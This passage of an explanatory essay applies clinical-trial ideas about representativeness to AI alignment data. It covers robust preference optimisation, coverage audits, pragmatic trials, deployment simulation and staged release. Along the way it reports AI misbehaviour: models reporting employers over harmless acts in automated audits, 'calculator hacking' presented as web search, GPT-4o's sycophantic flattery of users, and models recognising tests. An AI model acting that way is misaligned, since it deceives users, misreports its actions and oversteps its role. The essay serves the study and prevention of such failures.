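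More recent methods prepare for other kinds of change. Several build on direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) trains against the worst case among all distributions within a set distance of the training data. Standard DPO performed worse when the reward used for evaluation differed from the one used in training, and the paper's two robust versions consistently did better. This is evidence about changes in what people prefer rather than in what the model has to do.

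*Leveraging Robust Optimization for LLM Alignment under Distribution Shifts* (2025) deals with datasets whose answers come from several sources, only some of which match what people want. The method estimates how well each example matches and concentrates on the worst cases among the relevant examples. This should reduce the risk of giving the worst data the most weight, if the estimates are good.

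Jian and Yang's method protects against changes in the shares of the groups, the prompts within each group and people's preferences between answers. It reweights the groups, slightly alters the numerical representation of each prompt during training, and allows for some preference labels being wrong. In their experiments, it did about as well as standard DPO and earlier robust methods, or better, so the additional protection did not always improve results.

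The developer still has to decide how large a change to prepare for. Jian and Yang measure a change in group shares as half the sum of the absolute differences. For the covered part of the worked dataset, the distance from the training mix to the deployment mix is

½ × (|0.625 − 0.9| + |0.375 − 0.1|) = 0.275.

If a developer allowed for a distance of only 0.1, the protected range would not include its actual users. Allowing for 0.9 would also cover a product in which nearly every chat involves tools, but the model might then do worse on the chats users actually have.

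For a simplified class of models, Jian and Yang also prove a limit on how far the trained parameters can be from the best ones. The limit is inversely proportional to the fourth root of the size of the smallest group. To halve it, the developer in the worked example would need at least 16,000 examples of each kind, up from 1,000 chats with tools and 9,000 plain chats. If a group has no examples, the result gives no limit. Altering the representation of a chat prompt may prepare a model for unfamiliar wording, but is unlikely to make the chat resemble several hours of work with a company mailbox.

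### What reweighting saves

The best argument for reweighting is that it is quick and takes little work. Degtiar and Rose regard good study design as the best solution, but add that drawing participants at random from the target population is usually infeasible. Collecting more alignment data is easier than recruiting patients, but still slow. The developer in the worked example would need 4,400 more chats with tools to bring their share up to 37.5 per cent without discarding anything, and someone would have to write and check an answer for each. The developer could instead calculate weights the same day and update them whenever use changed. The robust versions of DPO also fit into existing training software, according to the 2025 paper that introduced them.

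This argument is convincing for correcting an estimate. A developer with usage records and test results for each kind of situation has little excuse for publishing 1.3 per cent when its own data imply 2.1, though it should also state which part of use the corrected figure covers.

The saving is less certain for training, because weighting multiplies the faults of the existing examples as well as their strengths. If 20 of the 1,000 chats with tools contain bad answers, a weight of 3.75 makes them count as 75. Baines and colleagues found that 164 contrary examples among 8,192 could overturn what a model had learned from documents. Weighting also can't change the answers themselves, and in Anthropic's experiments, rewriting the answers helped far more than adding situations that resembled the test.

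Reweighting is most promising for attributes such as language. Software can identify the language of a request, usage records show how common each language is, and most datasets contain at least some examples in the larger ones. Weighting languages other than English up from 5 to 20 per cent of the data still leaves an effective sample size of 68 per cent of the original. A developer should also check that the few examples resemble real requests, since translated textbook questions are poor evidence of how people ask for help in those languages.

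## Remedy two: auditing what the data covers

Reweighting cannot make up for situations that have no examples in the dataset, and developers can add examples only after noticing that they are missing. A coverage audit is meant to reveal these gaps by systematically comparing the situations in the dataset with those the model will meet. Medical researchers similarly compare the people in trials with the people who have the disease, and use patient records to work out which exclusions change a trial's result.

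### Comparing enrolled patients with the treated population

The usual measure is the participation-to-prevalence ratio:

ratio = group's share of trial participants ÷ group's share of patients with the disease.

*An Examination of Demographic Involvement in Minimally Invasive Glaucoma Surgery* uses the convention that a group is under-represented if its ratio is below 0.8 and over-represented if it is above 1.2. *Participation of Women in Cardiovascular Trials From 2017 to 2023* reports ratios for women of 0.59 in trials on atrial fibrillation and other arrhythmias, 0.74 in stroke trials and 1.44 in obesity trials.

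Averages can hide the largest gaps in coverage. *Quantification of Age and Sex Ratio Differences between Trial and Target Population* reports that participants in trials of new drugs were, on average, about five years younger than the patients the drugs were for. The difference was about ten years in diseases whose patients are over 70 on average. In diseases of people under 40, participants were older than the patients.

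For alignment data, the ratio is p ÷ q, where p is a situation's share of the data and q is its share of use. In the worked dataset, the ratio is 1.8 for plain chat, 0.33 for chat with tools and 0 for autonomous tasks. Researchers can use it to find what is missing, but to judge whether a gap matters they also need outcomes, such as the serious adverse events that Hanlon and colleagues compared.

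### Trial Pathfinder

In 2021, Ruishan Liu, James Zou and colleagues published a tool in *Nature* that tests eligibility criteria on the records of ordinary patients. According to Stanford HAI's announcement, *AI Expands the Reach of Clinical Trials* (2021), they built it because eight in ten patients with advanced non-small-cell lung cancer did not qualify for drug trials, and because the criteria varied even between trials of the same cancer at the same stage. Zou said that investigators sometimes just copied the criteria from earlier studies.

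Trial Pathfinder uses patient records to imitate a finished trial, as Orcutt and colleagues later did. It selects patients using a set of eligibility criteria, estimates the treatment's effect among them, and repeats this with other sets. A criterion's Shapley value is the average change in the estimated effect when that criterion is added to each possible combination of the others.

A hypothetical trial has two criteria, A and B. The hazard ratio for death is 0.80 with neither criterion, 0.78 with A alone, 0.84 with B alone and 0.80 with both. Adding A changes the ratio by −0.02 if B is absent and by −0.04 if B is present, so A's Shapley value is the average, −0.03. B's is +0.03. A lower ratio means a larger benefit, so the tool would keep A and drop B.

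The researchers applied the method to the records of 61,094 patients with this lung cancer. Relaxing the criteria doubled the number who qualified. According to *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design*, it also lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05, so the treatments looked slightly better in the wider group. Only 30 per cent of the patients who had received the treatments met the original criteria. Some common criteria, including limits on laboratory results, barely changed the estimated effect. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has finalised guidance on broadening such criteria for cancer trials, as RAPS's *FDA finalizes three guidances to broaden cancer clinical trial eligibility* reports.

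The result is better partly because the tool is designed to keep the criteria that make a treatment look more effective. Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (*Data-driven trial design*, 2026) applied a modified version of the tool to dupilumab, a drug for asthma and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). The table gives the rate of flare-ups on dupilumab divided by the rate on standard treatment.

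| Patients compared | COPD: patients | COPD: ratio | Asthma: patients | Asthma: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial | 939 | 0.77 | 954 | 0.54 |
| Records, no trial criteria | 388,051 | 0.65 | 915,154 | 0.61 |
| Records, all criteria that could be applied | 4,333 | 0.51 | 115,761 | 0.48 |
| Records, criteria the tool kept | 118,739 | 0.35 | 219,580 | 0.43 |

Makgoeng and colleagues, who work for Pfizer, write that the estimates changed by less than 10 per cent. But in their own figures for COPD, the ratio fell by 31 per cent, from 0.51 to 0.35, which took it even further from the original trial's 0.77. Removing every criterion instead made the drug look weaker. The tool had therefore found a larger group of patients in whom dupilumab seemed to work especially well. This is useful to a company recruiting for a trial but provides little information about the patients left out.

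A developer could use the method to learn which features of a situation change how well alignment training works. But the developer should not adopt the selection rule, because the situations where training works worst are the ones it most needs to include.

### Diversity action plans

Once a trial has finished, comparing its participants with patients cannot change who took part. In 2022, the US Congress gave the FDA the power to require diversity action plans, in which a company sets enrolment goals for its trial in advance, justifies them and explains how it will meet them. The FDA's draft *Diversity Action Plans to Improve Enrollment of Participants from Underrepresented Populations* (2024) set out the details.

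The final guidance was due around June 2025. The FDA instead removed the draft from its website, as AgencyIQ describes in *FDA pulls diversity action plan guidance, other diversity programs after executive order*. A court ordered the government to restore the page, which now carries a notice that the administration rejects its contents. Alkhafaji, Reynolds and colleagues still described the guidance as a draft in August 2026, in *Feasibility of EHR-based prescreening for an adjuvant breast cancer trial*. An article on JD Supra explains that the requirement applies only to trials that begin enrolling at least 180 days after the final guidance appears, so companies do not yet have to comply.

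The FDA did finalise broader advice in December 2025, *Enhancing Participation in Clinical Trials* (2025), which recommends ways to enrol a more representative population. The law firm Gibson Dunn compared it with the 2020 version in its *DEI Task Force Update* (2025) and found that the agency had removed the word "diversity" but kept most of the substance.

Even a binding plan might not achieve much. *Equity and representation in oncology clinical evidence for FDA-approved treatments* found that enrolment in cancer trials improved modestly for women, did not improve significantly for Black or Hispanic patients and declined slightly for older adults. Many of those trials had probably begun before the 2022 law, so they are not a fair test of it. But the paper warns that submitting a plan does not guarantee a company will meet its targets, especially if restrictive eligibility criteria and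 the choice of hospitals stay the same.

### What six health benchmarks leave out

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2026) audits AI data in this way. The researchers, all at Apple, collected 20,034 questions from six public benchmarks for health chatbots and removed those that seemed to come from health professionals. They classified the remaining 18,707 by 16 fields, including the user's age group, the purpose of the question and whether it contained test results.

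| Purpose of the question or visit | Share of benchmark questions | Share of visits to US doctors' offices |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a chronic disease | 5.5% | 39% |
| Prevention | 2.7% | 23% |
| New symptoms | 24.2% | 24% |

Only 4.6 per cent of the questions concerned people over 65, and 6.4 per cent concerned children. Laboratory results appeared in 5.2 per cent. Text copied from medical records, such as a discharge summary, appeared in 0.6 per cent, although patients increasingly bring such documents to chatbots. Malaria was the subject of 39 questions and tuberculosis of 25.

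The most worrying gap is that the benchmarks contain hardly any conversations with someone in crisis. This gap appears only when two fields are combined, because the benchmarks do contain both crises and conversations. Seventy-three questions involved suicidal thoughts, but 62 of these were posts from a medical forum. Only nine came from the newer benchmarks, which consist of simulated dialogues and data from wearable devices.

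Some of the other gaps are probably smaller than they look. People don't use chatbots for the same things they see doctors about, and Rajkomar and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is approximate. A sample of real health chats would have been a better target. The age figures also depend on what users mention, so a 70-year-old who asks about a headache without giving an age counts as an ordinary adult. The audit did not test whether models do worse on the questions missing from the benchmarks. Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the benchmarks provide no evidence about those questions, and propose that every benchmark should report its composition, as trial reports describe who enrolled.

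The researchers used GPT-5.2 to label most of the questions. On one benchmark, its labels matched those of Claude Opus 4.5 90 per cent of the time, and two physicians who reviewed 80 questions found 97 per cent of the labels reasonable. Simple keyword rules did much worse on the wearable data. They marked all 1,750 fitness questions as involving obesity and all 1,521 sleep questions as involving insomnia, so the researchers discarded those labels.

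### Auditing alignment data step by step

A developer can audit its alignment data in much the same way:

1. Choose the dimensions. Seven likely ones are tools, autonomy, the presence of a user, language, length, stakes and conflict between goals. Define the values so that labellers can apply them consistently. For tools, these might be "none", "available but unused" and "used".
2. Label the alignment data and a random sample of real use by the same rules, and have people check some of the labels.
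3. Cross-tabulate the labels, counting how many examples and how many real uses fall into each combination.
4. List the cells that occur in use but have few or no examples. Add any that a planned product will create.
5. Test the model in those cells, starting with the ones that are most common or where misbehaviour would do the most damage.
6. Decide what to add to the training data. If the model already behaves well in a cell, continued testing may be enough.

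The second step is harder than it looks. Alkhafaji and colleagues used a database search to find candidates for a breast cancer trial at a Texas hospital network. Of the 123 patients it found, only 18 were eligible, and it missed three eligible patients whom doctors noticed. One reason was that the search could not read scanned reports, which contained details such as tumour size. Software can easily label the language of an AI conversation, but a conflict between goals may be as hard to detect as trial eligibility. In Anthropic's mailbox test, a reader could find the conflict only by reading several emails together.

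In the worked dataset, the third step would reveal that autonomous tasks make up 20 per cent of use and have no examples. Suppose the developer then runs 300 test episodes that are representative of these tasks, and the model never misbehaves. By Kaur's calculation, the developer can then put the rate below about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Taking the measured rates in the other cells as exact, the overall rate is at most

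1.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 1.9 per cent.

Without the test, the upper limit was 21.7 per cent.

If the model had misbehaved in 12 of the 300 episodes, the estimate for autonomous tasks would be 4 per cent, with an interval from about 2 to 7 per cent. The overall rate would then be between about 2.1 and 3.1 per cent. The developer would know how large the problem was but would still have to fix it.

Both calculations assume that the episodes are independent and resemble real tasks. Three hundred variations on one mailbox story would be closer to one episode repeated 300 times. Some harms are also too rare for this approach. Kaur calculates that if the feared rate of harm is below about 1 in 70,000, even 100,000 clean prompts can't provide useful evidence that a model's actual rate is half that rate.

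### Counting combinations

Checking each dimension separately can miss an important gap, as the health benchmarks showed. Software testers look for such gaps by measuring combinatorial coverage, the share of all possible combinations of values that appear in a set of tests. They can calculate it for pairs of dimensions, triples and so on.

Here is a small dataset with three yes-or-no dimensions, which make eight cells:

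| Tools in use | No user present | Goals conflict | Examples in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | None |
| No | Yes | No | None |
| No | No | Yes | None |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | None |

Each of the three pairs of dimensions has four combinations of values, and all 12 appear in the data, so coverage of pairs is 100 per cent. Coverage of triples is four out of eight, or 50 per cent. A developer who checked only pairs would miss the mailbox case in the last row, in which the model uses tools, has no user present and faces a conflict between goals.

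For k yes-or-no dimensions, the number of combinations of t values is

C(k, t) × 2ᵗ,

where C(k, t) is the number of ways to choose t dimensions from k. Ten dimensions make 1,024 full cells but only 180 pairs and 960 triples. Each situation covers 45 of the pairs at once, so six well-chosen situations are enough to cover all 180, and 13 are enough for the triples. These are the numbers needed for each combination to appear at least once. Estimating how often a model misbehaves takes far more.

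Covering pairs or triples makes sense if failures depend on only a few features at a time. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found that most failures in the ordinary software systems they studied depended on one or two conditions, and none on more than six. Language models may differ, so a developer should treat this as a starting point and check it against the model's failures.

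### Letting a model search for gaps

Writing hundreds of realistic episodes for each empty cell is slow, but language models can now do much of it. One example is Petri, an open-source automated auditing agent that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher describes a situation in a sentence or two. An auditor model then plays the user, simulates the results of any tool calls and continues the conversation for many turns, adapting to the tested model's responses. Another model scores the transcript for problems such as deception.

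In its first trial of Petri, Anthropic ran 111 such descriptions on 14 models. Some models tried to report their employer even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as pouring clean water into the sea, a case few people would have thought to include in a list of cells.

An agent that adapts its approach can also provide more evidence per test. Kaur considers a procedure that provokes harm from an unsafe model 90 per cent of the time and from a safe one 10 per cent of the time. A single clean result is then nine times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. With a fixed set of prompts, it would take about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence that the rate of harm is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. The advantage disappears if the procedure provokes harm from safe models as often as from unsafe ones.

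But an agent that looks for trouble does not measure how often trouble occurs in real use. It may also invent tool results that look artificial, which could help the model recognise the test. Developers should use such agents to find weak cells, then use representative episodes to estimate how often trouble occurs in those cells.

The document that tells a model how to behave can also have gaps. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Sleight and colleagues generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as business success and social fairness. They compared the responses of 12 models, on the theory that models diverge where written guidance is vague or contradictory. The models differed substantially in more than 70,000 cases. OpenAI's models also violated their own published specification several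 times as often on requests with high disagreement.

Adding examples would not reliably fix such a gap, or the conflict that led Claude Opus 4.8 to mislabel transcripts, until someone decides which value should take priority. Without that decision, the people or models writing the example answers would also disagree about which value to favour.

### Objections to audits

An audit can compare only the dimensions someone thought of. The written criteria for clinical trials have the same problem. *Translating evidence into practice* applied trials' eligibility rules to ordinary patients and found the resulting groups still differed from the trial participants. Sometimes the rules widened the difference in the proportion of women. In the cancer trials that Orcutt and colleagues emulated, patients' prognosis mattered more than the written criteria. The model trained on poisonous fish recipes misbehaved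 when a user mentioned a fishing trip, and no sensible list of dimensions would include fishing.

Developers can reduce this problem by training a program to distinguish alignment examples from real requests within the same cell, using the full text instead of the labels. If the program usually succeeds, the examples and requests differ in a way the audit missed, and people can read the clearest cases to find out how. Many differences, such as spelling, will be harmless. The method also cannot cover uses that have not begun, so some risk of an unknown dimension remains.

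The number of cells is less of a problem, because a developer can check that the overall rate of misbehaviour is low without testing each cell separately. It can draw 300 episodes at random from all the use that the data does not cover. If the model misbehaves in none of them, the average rate across that use is below about 1 per cent, however many cells it spans. Testing every cell would take far more episodes. With three values for tools and two for each of the other dimensions, the seven listed above make 192 cells, and running 300 episodes in each would take 57,600, which is realistic only with automated agents. A low average could still hide a rare cell in which the model almost always misbehaves, so cells with high stakes need their own tests.

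A more serious objection is that the labels may not match what the model responds to. Anthropic trained on chats with unused tools, which would have filled a cell labelled "tools", but conduct improved only slightly. Training on examples of advice to users almost eliminated misbehaviour in autonomous situations, even though an audit would have shown those cells as empty. Counting examples alone would have led developers to choose the less effective data. Developers should therefore use cell counts to decide what to test, and use the test results to decide which cells need new data. They should also test some cells that look full, because having many examples does not prove that the training worked.

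Finally, developers may patch only the cells that the audit finds. A model trained on near-copies of a test can pass it without behaving better elsewhere, so every new audit would look like a success. To guard against this, developers can choose half of the weak cells at random, add training data for those and keep the other half for testing. Suppose misbehaviour averages 30 per cent in both halves beforehand. If it falls to 3 per cent in the patched cells and 5 per cent in the others, the model has learned something general. If it falls only to 28 per cent in the others, the new data has fixed only the patched cells, and the developer should expect similar failures in any cells that the audit missed.

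## Remedy three: training and testing under ordinary conditions of use

An audit finds only the gaps that someone thinks to look for. Medicine also addresses the narrowness of trials by running some trials under ordinary conditions with few exclusions. A developer can similarly draw training data, tests or both from real use of the model.

### Explanatory and pragmatic trials

In 1967, the French statisticians Daniel Schwartz and Joseph Lellouch distinguished explanatory trials, which test whether a treatment can work under ideal conditions, from pragmatic trials, which test whether it does work in usual care. In their summary, quoted in *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials*, the explanatory investigator defines the treatment strictly and chooses patients to fit it, while the pragmatic investigator starts with the patients who will receive the treatment and defines it loosely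 enough to fit them.

Schwartz and Lellouch thought that investigators often want to guide real decisions but design an explanatory trial by default. *The PRECIS-2 tool* (Loudon, Treweek and colleagues, 2015) scores nine features of a trial's design from 1 (very explanatory) to 5 (very pragmatic) to help investigators notice this. A trial of treatments for Bell's palsy, a facial weakness, gets 2 for eligibility because a senior hospital specialist had to confirm a diagnosis that family doctors usually make alone. A trial in rural South Africa gets 5 because it accepted a rough clinical diagnosis of asthma without the standard breathing tests. A trial can exclude patients whom the treatment is known to harm and still score 5, since doctors would not give them the treatment anyway.

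### The Salford and RECOVERY trials

Most trials in COPD, a lung disease whose symptoms sometimes flare up, represent less than a quarter of patients, according to *Salford Lung Study in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (SLS COPD)*. The Salford trial admitted patients aged 40 or over who had had a flare-up in the past three years (Bakerly, Woodcock and colleagues, 2015, *The Salford Lung Study protocol*). Investigators randomly assigned 2,799 patients from 75 general practices to a new once-daily inhaler or their existing treatment, and followed them through electronic medical records.

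Among patients who had a flare-up in the year before the trial, the new inhaler reduced the rate of flare-ups by 8.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 15.2). NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 1.74 a year with the new inhaler and 1.90 in the comparison group, or about one fewer flare-up a year for every six patients treated. The benefit is small, partly because the comparison group was also receiving treatment, but it is the figure a doctor needs when deciding whether to switch a patient's inhaler.

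Pragmatic designs have drawbacks. Patients and doctors in Salford knew who had the new inhaler, and I.M. Matters (2016) reports that the investigators acknowledged this could have biased the results. Ordinary records are also noisier than scheduled examinations, because they miss flare-ups that patients never mention. The measured effect also shrinks when patients don't take their pills. If a drug prevents 20 per cent of flare-ups in people who take it, but only 70 per cent do, the measured reduction will be about 14 per cent. Detecting the smaller effect takes about twice as many patients, since 1 ÷ 0.7² is 2.04.

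Rothwell adds that pragmatic trials do not necessarily have greater external validity. When patients and hospitals vary widely, the average effect may be hard to apply to any particular clinic. RECOVERY, a British trial of treatments for people in hospital with COVID-19, largely avoided this problem because it was very large and recorded how much help each patient needed with breathing. Its investigators gave 2,104 patients dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, and compared them with 4,321 who had usual care. These are the results they published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*:

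| Breathing support at entry | Patients | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care | Age-adjusted rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 1,007 | 29.3% | 41.4% | 0.64 (0.51 to 0.81) |
| Oxygen only | 3,883 | 23.3% | 26.2% | 0.82 (0.72 to 0.94) |
| None | 1,535 | 17.8% | 14.0% | 1.19 (0.92 to 1.55) |
| All patients | 6,425 | 22.9% | 25.7% | 0.83 (0.75 to 0.93) |

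Dexamethasone saved many patients on ventilators but showed no benefit in patients who did not need oxygen, and may have harmed them. A trial of only the mildest cases would have missed a life-saving drug, and a trial of only ventilated patients might have led doctors to give it to everybody. The overall fall in the death rate, 2.8 percentage points, is close to the result for patients on oxygen alone, but it does not show the much larger benefit for ventilated patients or the possible harm to those who did not need oxygen.

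### The nine domains applied to a dataset

*An application of PRECIS-2 to evaluate trial design* groups the PRECIS-2 domains in threes. The first three cover who takes part and where, the next three cover the treatment, and the last three cover the data. The right-hand column shows one way to apply the domains to fine-tuning.

| Domain | Most pragmatic choice in a trial | Counterpart in a fine-tuning dataset |
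|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Everyone who would get the treatment in usual care | Every kind of request the model will receive, including unclear ones |
| Recruitment | Patients who come to ordinary appointments | Requests from ordinary use instead of from paid writers |
| Setting | The kinds of clinic that will use the treatment | The products, languages and customers the model will serve |
| Organisation | Existing staff and equipment | Working tools with their usual faults, and the usual amount of human checking |
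| Flexibility in delivery | Doctors decide how to give the treatment | Customers' own system prompts and software |
| Flexibility in adherence | No special pressure on patients to comply | Users who ignore advice, change their minds or leave |
| Follow-up | No more checks than usual | Whole interactions, however long, from ordinary records |
| Primary outcome | A result that matters to patients | Effects on users and on other people |
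| Primary analysis | All data from all participants | Every sampled interaction, including failed and abandoned ones |

The two flexibility domains carry over least well, because a model can't skip its training the way a patient can skip a pill. The organisation domain carries over better. Rothwell describes a trial of preventive surgery on neck arteries that accepted only surgeons with an excellent safety record and rejected 40 per cent of applicants. In reports from other surgeons over the next five years, deaths from the operation were eight times as common. Training tasks are selective in the same way when every tool works and every web page is tidy, and they are even further from real work when the model never needs to use its tools.

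Training and tests should also last as long as ordinary use does. Rothwell notes that fewer than half of schizophrenia trials followed patients for more than six weeks, although the illness can last for decades. Alignment data made up of single exchanges likewise leaves out failures that occur fifty steps into a task. Outcome measures should also include effects on people outside the conversation. In Anthropic's mailbox test, the person at risk was an employee who never spoke to the model as a user.

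For the worked dataset, a proportional sample of 10,000 uses would contain about 5,000 plain chats, 3,000 chats with tools and 2,000 autonomous tasks. Suppose the developer tests the model on all of them and finds misbehaviour in 1 per cent of the plain chats and 4 per cent of each of the other two groups. The overall rate is then 2.5 per cent, with an interval from about 2.2 to 2.8 per cent. The original data were consistent with any rate from 1.7 to 21.7 per cent.

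Sampling supplies the situations, but someone still has to write or grade good conduct in 2,000 autonomous tasks, some of them hours long. Realistic data in one setting can also have side effects in another. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes adding tool tasks with a simulated user to the model's alignment training. Some of these tasks required the model to ask for missing information, and it then began asking needless questions in other conversations. Two additional graders, which penalised padding and withholding answers, reduced the problem.

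### Testing on real use

A developer that uses real conversations for both training and testing should keep the two sets apart, for the same reason it should not train on near-copies of a honeypot. Splitting by message is not enough, because one person's requests resemble each other. It is safer to reserve all conversations from some users for testing, along with all conversations from the most recent weeks.

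OpenAI has published the most detailed results from testing on real use, which it has called production evaluations and, more recently, deployment simulation. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, using software to remove identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then checks the reply for misbehaviour. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and can later compare the forecast with the actual rate. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

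OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) examines 13 cases in which the real rate of prohibited content, such as hateful or sexual material, changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 cases, while OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got seven right. The simulation's forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. GPT-5.2 judged 5.1 per cent of simulated conversations and 5.4 per cent of real ones to be tests, so evaluation awareness should distort these results less.

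The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and the real software. When they simulated GPT-5.4 in the same way for both sets of conversations, the change in users' requests accounted for errors of at most about 2.5-fold. A retrospective test on GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, showed that the method would have revealed the problem before release.

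The researchers also preregistered a harder comparison, predicting that the simulation would beat a forecast that repeated the previous model's rates. Over all 20 kinds of misbehaviour taken together, it did not (p = 0.66). It did better on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed most, but a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on those, and nobody knows before release which rates will change. The simulation is therefore more useful for warning of change than for estimating rates precisely.

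Agents are harder to simulate, because a new model will call tools that the old one did not. Letting it act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, close to chance, after the imitating model got access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only connections. The result is encouraging for coding, where a copy of the files recreates much of the setting, but simulating a company mailbox would also require imitating the people who reply.

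### Training on real use

Real conversations lack labels, but users often reveal what was wrong with an answer. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of learning from this feedback. One rewrites a poor answer using the user's next message, and the other uses a reward model that draws on the user's earlier conversations. Both improved personalisation and instruction following over strong baselines.

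Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a reward model. They show the model the user's next message and calculate how it would change the probability of each token in the earlier answer:

score of a token = log P(token | conversation, next message) − log P(token | conversation).

Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and tokens with negative scores less likely. For example, a user might ask for a yes or no, get a full sentence and complain. The model assigns the extra words a lower probability when the complaint is in its context, so they get negative scores and training discourages them. If the user changes the subject instead, the scores stay close to zero and training barely changes the model.

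The researchers trained two versions of Qwen3 8B on 14,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection. One used conversations selected for containing feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision, and the other used a random sample.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
| Following instructions | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
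| Maths and coding | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The random sample was closer to ordinary use, but the model learned less from it, much as dilution weakens the effect in a pragmatic trial. The filter that produced the selected set keeps only about 3 per cent of WildChat. A developer with plenty of traffic may prefer to filter its training data the same way and keep the unfiltered sample for testing.

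Fine-tuning a model to imitate the logged assistant's answers is a much worse approach. When Kleine Buening and colleagues did this with the smaller Qwen3 4B, four of its five scores fell, and its general chat score halved from 37.9 to 18.9. Older models had written the answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

None of the five tests measures how a model behaves as an agent, so these gains are not evidence that good conduct carries over to excluded situations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour, because the method can't distinguish a helpful correction from a manipulative one.

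### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned how badly signals from real use can mislead when it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons that users press. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. With invented numbers, suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.6 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the total is

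main score + w × user score,

the flattering answer wins as soon as w exceeds two thirds. Each signal may be useful alone, and a modest change in their balance can still reverse what the model learns.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of a sycophantic model. The new model did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results were favourable. It changed the system prompt on the Sunday after the release and began restoring the old version of the model on the Monday.

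This case involved real users in ordinary conditions, but the wrong outcome was measured, an error that corresponds to PRECIS-2's eighth domain. Rothwell describes many treatments that improved a convenient marker but proved useless or harmful when trials measured what mattered to patients. A thumbs-up is such a marker, since it records how an answer felt at the time. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

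OpenAI has since used signs of user dissatisfaction to look for problems rather than to reward its models. Models search old conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then look for misconduct by the assistant that might explain it. The assistant is about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules in these conversations as in others. This is a safer use of the signal, but it would probably miss the flattery of April 2025, because many users enjoyed it.

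### Staged release with a randomised comparison

A developer can also release a model in stages, randomly assigning a small share of users to the new version while the rest keep the old one. If serious misbehaviour is no more common with the new version, the developer increases the share. Random assignment separates the model's effect from the effects of news events, holidays and changes in who uses it. OpenAI's small trial of GPT-4o used this design, so the design is useful only if the developer measures the right outcomes. These should include independent grades of conversations, and some should be measured weeks later.

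Rare misbehaviour takes a lot of traffic to detect. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 10 of every 100,000 conversations and the new one in 20. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.0002) ÷ 0.0001² ≈ 235,000 conversations.

A large developer can collect that many conversations in a day, but a hospital with its own assistant may never collect enough. Even more are needed if many of them come from the same people.

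*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which addresses studies comparing people with and without AI, lists other threats. Colleagues may influence each other, participants may also use a different model, and developers may update the model during the study. It recommends fixing the model version and considering how participants influence each other when choosing whom to randomise. For an office assistant, this could mean assigning whole teams. RECOVERY also suggests that a developer should record features such as tool use from the start, because an average over all users can hide a group for whom the new model is worse.

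A staged release also exposes real people to a model whose faults are not fully known, so it should come after tests in simulation. Developers should set a rule in advance for when to stop the release.

### Privacy and consent

The conversations that a developer may lawfully and decently use are not a random sample of all use. Williams and colleagues included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also left out temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from companies that build their own products on OpenAI's models. These exclusions probably remove many autonomous tasks.

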